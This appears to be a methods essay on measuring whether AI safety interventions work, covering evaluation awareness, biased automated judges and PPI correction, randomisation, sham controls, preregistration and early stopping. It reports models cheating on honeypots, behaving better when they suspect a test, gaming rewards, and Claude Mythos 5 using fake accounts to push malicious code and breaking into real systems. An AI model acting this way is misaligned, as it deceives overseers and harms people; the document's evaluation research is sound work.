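According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. This made it harder for researchers to tell whether the model's good behaviour was genuine. The problem has grown. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an audit in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect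 a substantive choice.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found test recognition in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema mainly objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, a reader can't correct the safety results for it.

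peralice's experiment gives a first estimate for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. The experiment used a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

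| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The improvement from one version to the next is twice as large when the prompt mentions a test. Differences between tasks can't explain the fall from 34% to 7%, because only that sentence in the prompt changed. But the sentence could also have worked as a hint to behave well. The results come from one honeypot and a couple of days of work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

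Even the 34% may understate how often the model cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, because it probably suspected one in some of the runs without the sentence. If it suspected a test in 43% of those runs and cheated in 7% of the runs where it did, it would have cheated in 54% of the rest. This is only an illustration, because the 43% comes from Anthropic's audits, which used different tasks.

Two other results from peralice fit this explanation. On a benchmark of such honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have an exploitable scoring flaw. Although one task can't establish a rate, it suggests that the honeypot score may overstate the model's honesty elsewhere.

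A safety intervention can change how well a model recognises tests. If the developer trains the model to refuse prompts that look like standard attack prompts, the model may learn to refuse mainly prompts of that kind. The attack success rate on the test would then fall by more than the risk in ordinary use does.

During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Either could explain a lower rate of bad behaviour on the test.

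Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the July test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

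A developer therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is, or dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

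### Comparing runs by voiced suspicion

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can separate the runs in which that reasoning mentions a suspected test from the runs in which it doesn't. Even if the intervention still seems to work in the second group, test recognition may explain the benefit.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A developer gives two models the same 100 scenarios, 50 obviously artificial and 50 realistic. The old model never voices suspicion, and it misbehaves in 20 of the artificial scenarios and 5 of the realistic ones. The new model voices suspicion in every artificial scenario and misbehaves in none of them, but it still misbehaves in 5 of the realistic ones.

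The training changed nothing in the 50 realistic scenarios, where comparing the models before and after training would show 5 failures each. Among runs without voiced suspicion, however, the rate of misbehaviour falls from 25% (25 in 100) to 10% (5 in 50), so the training seems to work even when the model suspects nothing. This comparison is misleading because the training changed which runs count as free of suspicion, so the two rates cover different sets of scenarios.

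Matching the scenarios doesn't solve the problem of unvoiced suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This was most common in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. A group of runs without voiced suspicion can therefore contain many in which the model suspected a test.

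How often a model says it suspects a test also depends on how it phrases its refusals. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and changes in their wording, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. If a model tends to mention tests when it refuses, sorting runs by these comments puts many refusals in one group. That group will look safer even if suspicion had no effect on what the model did.

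Written reasoning may also become a less useful guide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

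Developers can still learn a few things by comparing the runs where a model says it may be in a test with the runs where it doesn't. If the model misbehaves while voicing suspicion, suspicion alone is not enough to make it behave. If it behaves much better when it voices suspicion, the developer has good reason to investigate. Similar behaviour in both groups is only mildly reassuring, and the comparison can't show what the model would do if it suspected nothing.

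To get closer to that answer, the developer could run the old and new models on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and check whether the safety training helps equally in both versions. This takes a large sample because it compares two differences, each with its own error. With the rates from the running example and 40 separate prompts in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points, larger than the 20-point effect. With 400 prompts in each group, it is about 8 points. Removing the obvious signs also doesn't guarantee that the model treats the situation as real.

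Researchers can also try to suppress the internal signals associated with a model recognizing that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model's alignment scores got somewhat worse, which suggests that recognizing tests had been improving them. But a model might also represent its suspicion in ways the suppression doesn't affect.

Developers can check an intervention in ordinary use without having to make a test look real. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. The developer in the running example could first release the new model to a small share of its users. Blinded raters could then compare the new model's answers to harmful requests with the old model's answers to similar requests from the remaining users.

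## Correcting for the errors of automated judges

Many safety tests use an automated judge, a language model that scores the answers, because one person can mark 80 answers in an afternoon but not 80,000. Scoring more answers narrows the interval but doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when judges had a substantial bias, 90% intervals based on their raw scores never contained the true value.

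Suppose the developer tries a second safety recipe, which teaches the model to open its answers with an apology and a warning. It sends 400 new prompts to both the old model and the new one. The judge marks 30% of the old model's answers as harmful and 18% of the new model's. The 12-point fall has a 95% interval of about 6 to 18 points and a p-value below 0.001. But the judge may simply be worse at spotting harm that follows an apology.

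### Errors that differ between arms

A judge can miss a harmful answer or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is *p*, and the judge misses a share β of the harmful answers and raises false alarms on a share α of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

(1 − β)*p* + α(1 − *p*)

The error in that arm is therefore α(1 − *p*) − β*p*, the false alarms minus the misses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that a comparison is wrong by exactly the difference between the two arms' errors. Epidemiologists have used the same algebra since the 1950s for diagnostic tests that work better in one group than in another.

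If α and β are the same in both arms, a judge that does better than chance shrinks the difference but keeps its direction. For example, a judge that misses 40% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms would turn a true fall from 30% to 10% into a measured fall from 18% to 6%. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a difference or reverse one. Suppose both of the developer's models have a true rate of 30%, and the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out on the old model. If the judge misses 40% of the new model's harmful answers and raises no false alarms on it, the measured rates are 30% and 18%, which is what the developer saw.

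Safety training can easily cause such a gap because it changes the style of answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) changed answers only by adding an apology at the start. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), this shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Style can also make an intervention look worse. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a method that replaces flat refusals with harmless discussion of the topic, and in some tests a safety classifier flagged more answers as unsafe. The researchers suspect that the classifier reacted to the style, but without human labels they couldn't rule out real harm. They also found a harmful answer that the classifier had labeled safe.

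When Wan and colleagues compared automated judges, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks, but only 5 of the 22 from Llama 2. This difference in misses is largely why the classifier rated Llama 3 as the safer model. Fourteen of the 16 missed Llama 3 answers were responses to requests for misinformation, and some of these misses may reflect a different definition of harm rather than a mistake.

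A judge's overall accuracy score can hide differences in its error rate between prompts. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then used follow-up prompts that pressured them in different ways. A judge marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Across all prompts, the judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, but there were only 48 answers per prompt, so this spread could be due to chance.

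Crayton's comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. Under the judge's scores, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. Under the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scorers. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the choice of scorer can change a conclusion, but not which scorer was right.

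### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any machine-made prediction, and it needs no assumptions about how the judge works. For the developer's new model, the steps are:

1. Average the judge's marks over all outputs. The judge marked 72 of 400 as harmful, or 18%.
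2. Have humans label a random subset, and average the human mark minus the judge's mark. On 50 outputs, humans find 15 harmful and the judge 9, so the average difference is 6/50, or 12 points.
3. Add the two numbers. The corrected rate is 30%.

The 95% interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²_diff/*n* + *s*²_judge/*N*)

where *s*²_diff is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences on the *n* labelled outputs, and *s*²_judge is the variance of the judge's marks on all *N* outputs. If all six disagreements are harmful answers that the judge missed, the differences are 1 for six outputs and 0 for the other 44, and their variance is about 0.106. The variance of the judge's marks is about 0.148. Dividing by 50 and 400 gives 0.0021 and 0.0004, so the margin is about 10 points and the interval runs from roughly 20% to 40%.

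The 50 human labels account for about 85% of that uncertainty. Having the judge score 40,000 outputs instead of 400 would narrow the interval only to 21–39%, while labelling 50 more outputs by hand would narrow it to about 23–37%.

The developer has to do the same for the old model. Suppose that humans and the judge each mark 15 of 50 old-model outputs as harmful, but the judge misses two that humans marked and wrongly flags two others. The old model's corrected rate is then also 30%. The estimated fall is zero, and if we treat the arms as separate samples, its interval runs from a 13-point rise to a 13-point fall. The corrected data give no evidence that the recipe works, although the judge's raw marks had seemed to show clearly that it does.

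PPI in this form can be worse than ignoring the judge. The 50 human labels alone would give an interval of about 17–43% for the new model. If the judge had missed nine harmful answers and raised three false alarms, the corrected rate would still be 30%, but the interval would widen to 16–44%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

human rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

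Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The software estimates λ from the data, so a judge that adds little information gets a weight near zero.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Another correction works backwards from the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the notation above, it estimates the true rate as

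(measured rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

Using this formula with α and β measured on one model can give the wrong rate for another. In the developer's example, the judge misses 13% of the old model's harmful answers and raises false alarms on 6% of its harmless ones. Applying those error rates to the new model's 18% gives a corrected rate of 15%, but the labels for the new model's own answers point to 30%. The correction would enlarge the false improvement from 12 points to 15.

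Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. The model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval (6 to 24) did not include the true value. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and Fiedler advises caution about any estimate from such a poor judge.

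### Why high agreement with humans isn't enough

Researchers often label a small sample, report that the judge agrees well with humans, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice in September 2026, with biased judges and no true difference between conditions. On five-point scales, false positives were most common when common agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no marks, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one scenario with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%. With PPI-corrected tests, the rate stayed close to 5%.

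Agreement statistics pool all the answers, so they don't show whether the errors favour one arm. The peak at high agreement probably arises because a judge that makes few random mistakes adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. In the developer's example, the judge and the humans agree on 90 of the 100 labelled answers, and kappa is about 0.75. A report could truthfully call this substantial agreement and then present a 12-point improvement that came entirely from the judge's errors.

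Arawjo also demonstrates the problem using 860 real essays that students learning English wrote on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models from different providers scored the same essays, and its average scores agreed with the human scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. Yet the panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. The panel had mainly overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

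With PPI, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction 300 times, each time choosing at random which essays to label, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of the repeats. Using several judges didn't prevent the false finding. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the same weakness in four safety judges, which on some kinds of harmful request almost always agreed but were consistently wrong by human standards.

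A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example, Arawjo gave a judge a bias toward long answers and tested an instruction that made answers better and shorter. The raw scores showed no difference, while the corrected ones showed a gain of 1.4 points out of 25. The same problem could arise when safety training replaces long answers with short refusals.

### When a judge is worth using

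The benefit of a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the human ones. With *n* labelled outputs out of *N*, the effective number of human labels is about

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

For the developer's new model, ρ² is about 0.51, so the 50 labels give as much precision as about 90 would without the judge. If the judge had made nine misses and three false alarms, ρ² would be 0.14 and the 50 labels would be equivalent to only 57.

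Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each human label as informative as roughly one and a half labels. Below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.4, the judge isn't worth using. He recommends at least 30 human labels per arm, with 15 as the bare minimum. These are rules of thumb from simulations. The gain can be small in absolute terms, since with 30 labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of about 17 labels. For the original test of 40 prompts per arm, the developer would do better to have people mark all 80 answers.

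A judge's errors are harder to correct for when harm is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. Such a sample gives no information about how often the judge misses harm. If the humans and the judge also agree on all 50, the variance of the differences is zero and the formula treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers per arm in that case, one miss and one false alarm. This prevents false certainty, but measuring how many harmful answers the judge misses still requires labelling more of them.

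### What the judge sees

The prompt can also bias a judge's scores. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine models describe short animations of moving triangles. Three judge models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The researchers noticed that their prompt gave the judges an expected score for each clip, taken from the average for human adults. They removed the expected scores and had the same judges score the same descriptions again.

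For clips in which one triangle coaxes or tricks the other, the average score fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and in a second version of the experiment it fell from 2.33 to 2.25. The expected score for these clips was 4 to 5, so it had probably pulled the judges' scores up slightly. The median scores and the main conclusions didn't change.

This is only mild reassurance about unblinded judges. In both versions, the judges still saw what kind of clip it was and what was supposed to happen in it. The expected score was also the same for every model under test, so it was unlikely to bias the judges towards any one model, whereas a label such as "safety-trained model" might. The developer can easily check for such bias by having the judge score every answer twice, once with the true model name and once with the names swapped. The simplest precaution is to leave the names out.

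### Choosing and labelling the subset

PPI assumes the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs in each arm. For a paired comparison, humans should label both models' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts. Labelling only convenient or interesting cases can give the wrong correction, because the judge's errors on those cases may differ from its errors on the rest.

Labelling only the answers that a judge has flagged saves work when most answers are refusals, but it can't reveal harmful answers that the judge marked safe, and those errors would make the developer's new recipe look good. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took this approach for its 6,642 human labels. Its four judges were often close to 50% accurate on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, but that set left out the easy refusals, so the figure understates how accurate they would be on all outputs.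 The labels were still useful for finding false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after correction. The developer can label flagged answers more often than others, as long as it also samples the rest and weights each label to account for how likely that answer was to be chosen.

The labelled outputs also have to be separate from any the developer used to write or improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise, the judge will do unusually well on them and the correction will be too small. As Fiedler points out, a developer who replaces the judge can keep the human labels, as long as the new judge scores the same labelled outputs. A new model under test generally needs its own labels for PPI.

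PPI assumes the human labels are correct. Raters therefore need a clear rubric, and they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge marked it. If a rater hopes the intervention works and their labels exaggerate the fall by 10 points, the corrected estimate will also exaggerate it by 10 points on average, however good the judge is.

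## Which other clinical-trial methods are feasible

Blinding and corrected judge scores deal with errors in how people and judges mark answers. Other errors come from how a developer decides who attacks which model, what to compare the new model with and when to stop testing. Medical researchers have methods for dealing with these errors too, and most cost an AI developer much less than they cost a hospital.

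### Random assignment

The developer in the running example doesn't need to divide its 40 prompts between the two models, because both can answer all of them. It needs random assignment mainly for people, whom it can't copy.

Suppose a developer hires 20 red-teamers to compare a new model with an old one. Each should attack only one model, since a tester who breaks one will try the same trick on the other. If the most experienced testers volunteer for the new model because it is the harder target, their skill will make it look worse than it is. The developer can prevent this by ranking the testers on a practice model, pairing neighbours in the ranking, and tossing a coin to decide who in each pair attacks the new model. Randomizing is free, but testers are expensive, and 20 of them give weak evidence. If 8 of 10 break the old model and 3 of 10 break the new one, Fisher's exact test gives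 a p-value of 0.07.

Kelly and colleagues advise matching the unit of randomisation to how participants influence one another. Red-teamers who share notes should therefore be assigned to the same model as a team, and the sample size is then the number of teams. Randomisation works poorly when there are few teams. If four teams are split evenly between two models, the two strongest will attack the same model one time in three.

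Each rater should get a random mixture of answers from the old and new models. If a strict rater marks the old model's answers and a lenient one marks the new model's, the new model will look safer. The developer should also send requests to the two models in a random, interleaved order, so that a change in the service partway through affects both equally.

The developer should also randomly split the prompts into one set for choosing between versions and another for measuring the winner. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test. With 40 prompts, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test, so the developer would need to write more. Prompts that share a template should all go into the same set.

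### Matched copies

Giving both models the same prompts removes differences in difficulty between the arms. If an intervention acts partway through a conversation, the developer can copy the conversation up to that point, then continue it once with the intervention and once without. This roughly doubles the number of answers to generate and score.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a related method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

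The method fails when the copy runs in a different environment from the original. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, and later measured 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. In longer conversations, the user also responds to different replies once the two versions diverge, so later differences no longer come from the intervention alone.

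### Sham controls

A placebo also shows how much patients improve from attention and expectation alone. Safety training has an equivalent problem, because any further training can change a model. Fraser and colleagues found that even training on ordinary instructions made models more harmful. Comparing the new model with the old one therefore mixes the effect of the safety examples with the effect of extra training.

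A sham control separates the effect of the safety examples' content from the effect of further training. The developer trains a third model from the same starting point, with the same settings and number of examples, but replaces the safety examples with inert ones. If the sham model gives 16 harmful answers in 40, the safety examples did more than the fall from 12 to 4 suggests, because they also offset the damage from further training. If it gives 8, half of the fall was unrelated to the content of the safety examples, and the remaining difference between 8 and 4 could easily be chance.

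The inert examples must not affect the safety behavior being measured. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of how harmless training in several languages affects measured safety, screened its training data with an automated safety classifier and removed 26 flagged or refusing items. Refusals left in the data would have acted as a small dose of safety training. The study also kept the data, their order and the number of passes the same in every arm, used three seeds, and had people read Korean answers without knowing which arm had produced them.

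Shuffling the real training data gives a stricter sham. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether small coding models could learn to repair their own errors. It compared training on 1,964 real pairs with training on the same number of shuffled pairs, in which the content no longer matched the task. The training objective and settings were identical. If both versions had helped equally, that would have meant the models learned the form of a repair rather than its substance.

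A safety developer could create a sham control by shuffling which requests in its training data receive refusals. A model trained on the shuffled data might refuse more requests of every kind, which would lower the attack success rate even though the model had not learned which requests are dangerous. For a filter, the sham could block the same share of messages at random. If the real filter blocks 12% of all messages, random blocking would prevent about 12% of harmful answers.

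This method requires one sham run for every real training run, so three seeds per arm means three more runs. Researchers need the sham runs to claim that the safety examples caused the improvement, but a company that is only deciding whether to release the new model can skip them, because the old model is the right comparison for that decision.

### A written plan

A plan that the developer fixes before seeing results stops it from choosing the analysis that looks best afterwards. In the running example, the plan would state:

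- the claim and the effect size;
- the source and number of prompts, and how many answers each model gives;
- the rubric and the rules for excluding answers;
- the statistical test and the largest acceptable rise in wrongful refusals;
- when testing stops.

Gringras listed 29 choices that researchers could have made differently in a preregistered study of safety tests. Changing only the scoring rule, from a language-model judge to a simple keyword test for refusals, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

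A plan can also be wrong. Gringras later realised that some registered questions, meant to measure whether models tell users what they want to hear, didn't test a safety property. An addendum to the plan added a suitable test, and the original questions stayed in the study as a comparison without safety content. Because the plan was public, readers can see the change and judge it.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a naive guess that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The data didn't support it (p = 0.66). Their other comparison, with forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.047, which would not be significant after Holm's correction for the two tests. Their method did beat the naive guess for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, and without a preregistered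 plan, they could easily have presented this as the main result. The plan was imperfect, however, because the forecasts included a change that the team made to its method after GPT-5.4's release, though before it looked at the outcomes.

The main weakness of preregistration in AI research is that a developer can easily run the whole test privately, see that it works, and then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers addressed this by registering a test of models that didn't exist yet. They tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, published their protocol on March 25, 2026, and applied it to six models released later. Safety researchers could do the same with a training method by committing to try it on the next suitable open-weight model. Unlike repeated runs on the old model, this would also test whether the method works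 on a new starting model.

Software can enforce a study's plan at little expense. Reveron-Fonseca kept 64 new maps in a sealed set and recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis when opening the set. The software blocks the set from being opened again for a different analysis. The whole study ran on one laptop. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a program that checked the model's identifier after every request and stopped if it differed from the planned one. Those researchers leave the original file unchanged when they find a flaw in a registered plan.

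Writing a plan for a test like the developer's might take a day. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can increase stress and lengthen projects, although researchers generally recommend it. AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration, and Vaccaro urges them to encourage it through their submission and review guidelines.

The developer can fix the testers' time, number of attempts, goals and scoring in advance, but let them choose the attacks. A plan that also listed every attack would be a poor way to test a model against people who adapt.

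### Interim looks and early stopping

Suppose the safety training does nothing. The developer tests 40 prompts per arm and, if the p-value is above 0.05, adds 40 more per arm and tests again. It stops as soon as the result is significant, or after five rounds. Its chance of announcing a false improvement or deterioration is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test.

The measured difference fluctuates as answers come in. Each look at the data is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold, and the developer stops when it does, so a lucky streak that later answers would have diluted becomes the final result. Because the looks share data, the risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would with separate tests, but it still grows with each look. The table gives the standard figures for equally spaced looks at large samples.

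| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive if each look uses p < 0.05 | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Trials that plan interim looks use stricter thresholds. In the last column, the threshold is the same at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses a very strict threshold early and a looser one later. With one look halfway through, the developer would stop early only if the p-value was below about 0.005, and would otherwise use a threshold of about 0.048 at the end. This keeps the total false-positive risk at 5% and increases the required sample by only about 1%.

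Some newer methods let the developer check the results after every answer. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against the hypothesis that the intervention does nothing. The bet is fair if that hypothesis is true, so a large win is evidence against it. In the running example, the developer could start with 1 unit and, as in McNemar's test, use only the prompts where exactly one model gives a harmful answer. One fair bet multiplies the stake by 1.6 when the new model does better and by 0.4 when it does worse. It is fair because the two multipliers average 1.

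A fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. The developer can therefore stop whenever the stake reaches 20 and keep the false-positive risk at or below 5%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule to test language models. If the first seven prompts with changed results all favour the new model, the stake reaches about 27 and testing can stop. Being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. After ten improvements and two deteriorations, for example, the stake would be 17.6, just short of 20, although McNemar's exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.039.

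The method also suits adaptive attacks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a version that lets auditors choose later tests based on earlier results. In the developer's bet, a red-teamer can pick each prompt after seeing the previous answers, as long as both models get the same prompt.

Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes this for Bayesian intervals. The method requires a random order of prompts and a model that doesn't change during the test. It removes most of the temptation to stop on good news, but a little bias remains because intervals for low rates are narrower, so a lucky run of harmless answers can still end the test slightly early. Using a Bayesian analysis also doesn't automatically remove the problems caused by checking results repeatedly. *Claims,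 Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions.

Trials that stop early can overstate the benefit even when their stopping rule controls false positives. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million medical trials with one interim look and an O'Brien–Fleming threshold. In the roughly 47,000 trials that stopped early, the treatment appeared to prevent a median of 55% of bad outcomes, while the true median was 39%. The typical overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points in simulated trials that ran to their planned end and found a significant benefit.

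The researchers summarise this as a true benefit of about two-thirds of the observed one, though their median ratio of observed to true benefit, 1.37, implies closer to three-quarters. A stricter threshold helped little, and the number of bad outcomes mattered much more. Keeping the overestimate below 5 points required about 250 bad outcomes. The typical trial that stopped early had 72, and the developer has 16.

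The figures depend on how well the treatments really work. Liu and Garrison asked eight drug reviewers, who expected half of new preventive drugs to do nothing. With more pessimistic assumptions, the overestimate rose to 23.9 points. Safety interventions may work more often than that, and Liu and Garrison say treatments with much larger expected benefits, such as vaccines, need a separate simulation. But their results match those from a comparison between 91 real trials that stopped early and others that didn't.

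Medical researchers accept the added risk of a false positive from stopping a trial early for success, partly because continuing can deny patients a treatment that works. Running another 200 prompts doesn't delay anyone's treatment, so there is little reason to stop a cheap automated test early for success. Checking results partway through makes more sense when a test needs expensive training runs or expert red-teamers. Even then, stopping because an intervention looks useless is safer than stopping because it looks good, since it can't add false positives.

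### Replication by another team

A second team can catch errors the first team misses, such as a bug in the scoring code or a prompt set that happens to suit the intervention. Kelly and colleagues cite research from the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims held up with new data. About a third of reanalyses of existing data closely matched the original results. In fields that require researchers to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contained significant coding errors.

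These figures come from different kinds of checks. Running the original code on the original data finds bugs, and reanalyzing those data shows whether the result depends on the method of analysis. Only new data can show whether the intervention works beyond the first test. In the running example, an outside team would write its own prompts, use its own raters and test both models. Reusing the developer's 40 prompts and automated judge would reproduce their faults.

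The work might take a few weeks, but access is often the harder problem. Outsiders need the old model as well as the new one, and companies retire old models. To test the training method, they also need the training recipe and the budget to run it. Gringras published the code and asked for an independent replication because Claude Opus 4.6, the main model used to build the testing software, was also one of the six models under test.

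### A trial-style test of a safety layer

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* combines several of these methods. In that study, a safety layer built by the company Sword Health works alongside a chatbot. A small classifier reads each message in the context of the conversation and flags possible risk of self-harm or harm to others. A larger model then checks the flag, for example to rule out a figure of speech. If it confirms the risk, the layer gives the chatbot instructions for responding.

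The researchers created 200 patient profiles based on real accounts of mental-health problems. A language model played the patients in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B. Each conversation ran with the layer on until the layer first confirmed a risk. From that point the researchers continued it in two versions, one with the layer and one without. Removing duplicates and failures left 662 transcripts.

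Five licensed psychologists from outside the company rated the transcripts. They knew the study concerned model safety, but not that it compared two conditions. The same psychologist rated both versions of a conversation, in random order and not consecutively. If a rater saw a risk, they judged whether the chatbot's response was proper, too weak, too strong or absent.

| Chatbot | Proper responses, layer off | Proper responses, layer on | Gain in points (95% credible interval) |
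|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 (7.2 to 50.0) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 (39.3 to 73.5) |

Both intervals exclude zero, so the layer very probably improved the responses in these conversations. But the size of the gain for GPT-5-chat is very uncertain. The analysis allowed for differences between raters, but five raters are too few to measure those differences well.

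The researchers planned for at least 197 conversations with risk per chatbot. The psychologists found risk in 499 transcripts, 264 with the layer on and 235 with it off. There are therefore at most 235 matched pairs, or about 118 per chatbot, and the study reaches 197 only by counting the two versions of a conversation separately. Having fewer pairs hardly matters for gains of 26 and 59 points, but it does matter for side effects. The researchers report no meaningful increase in excessive responses, yet the interval for Qwen runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10.

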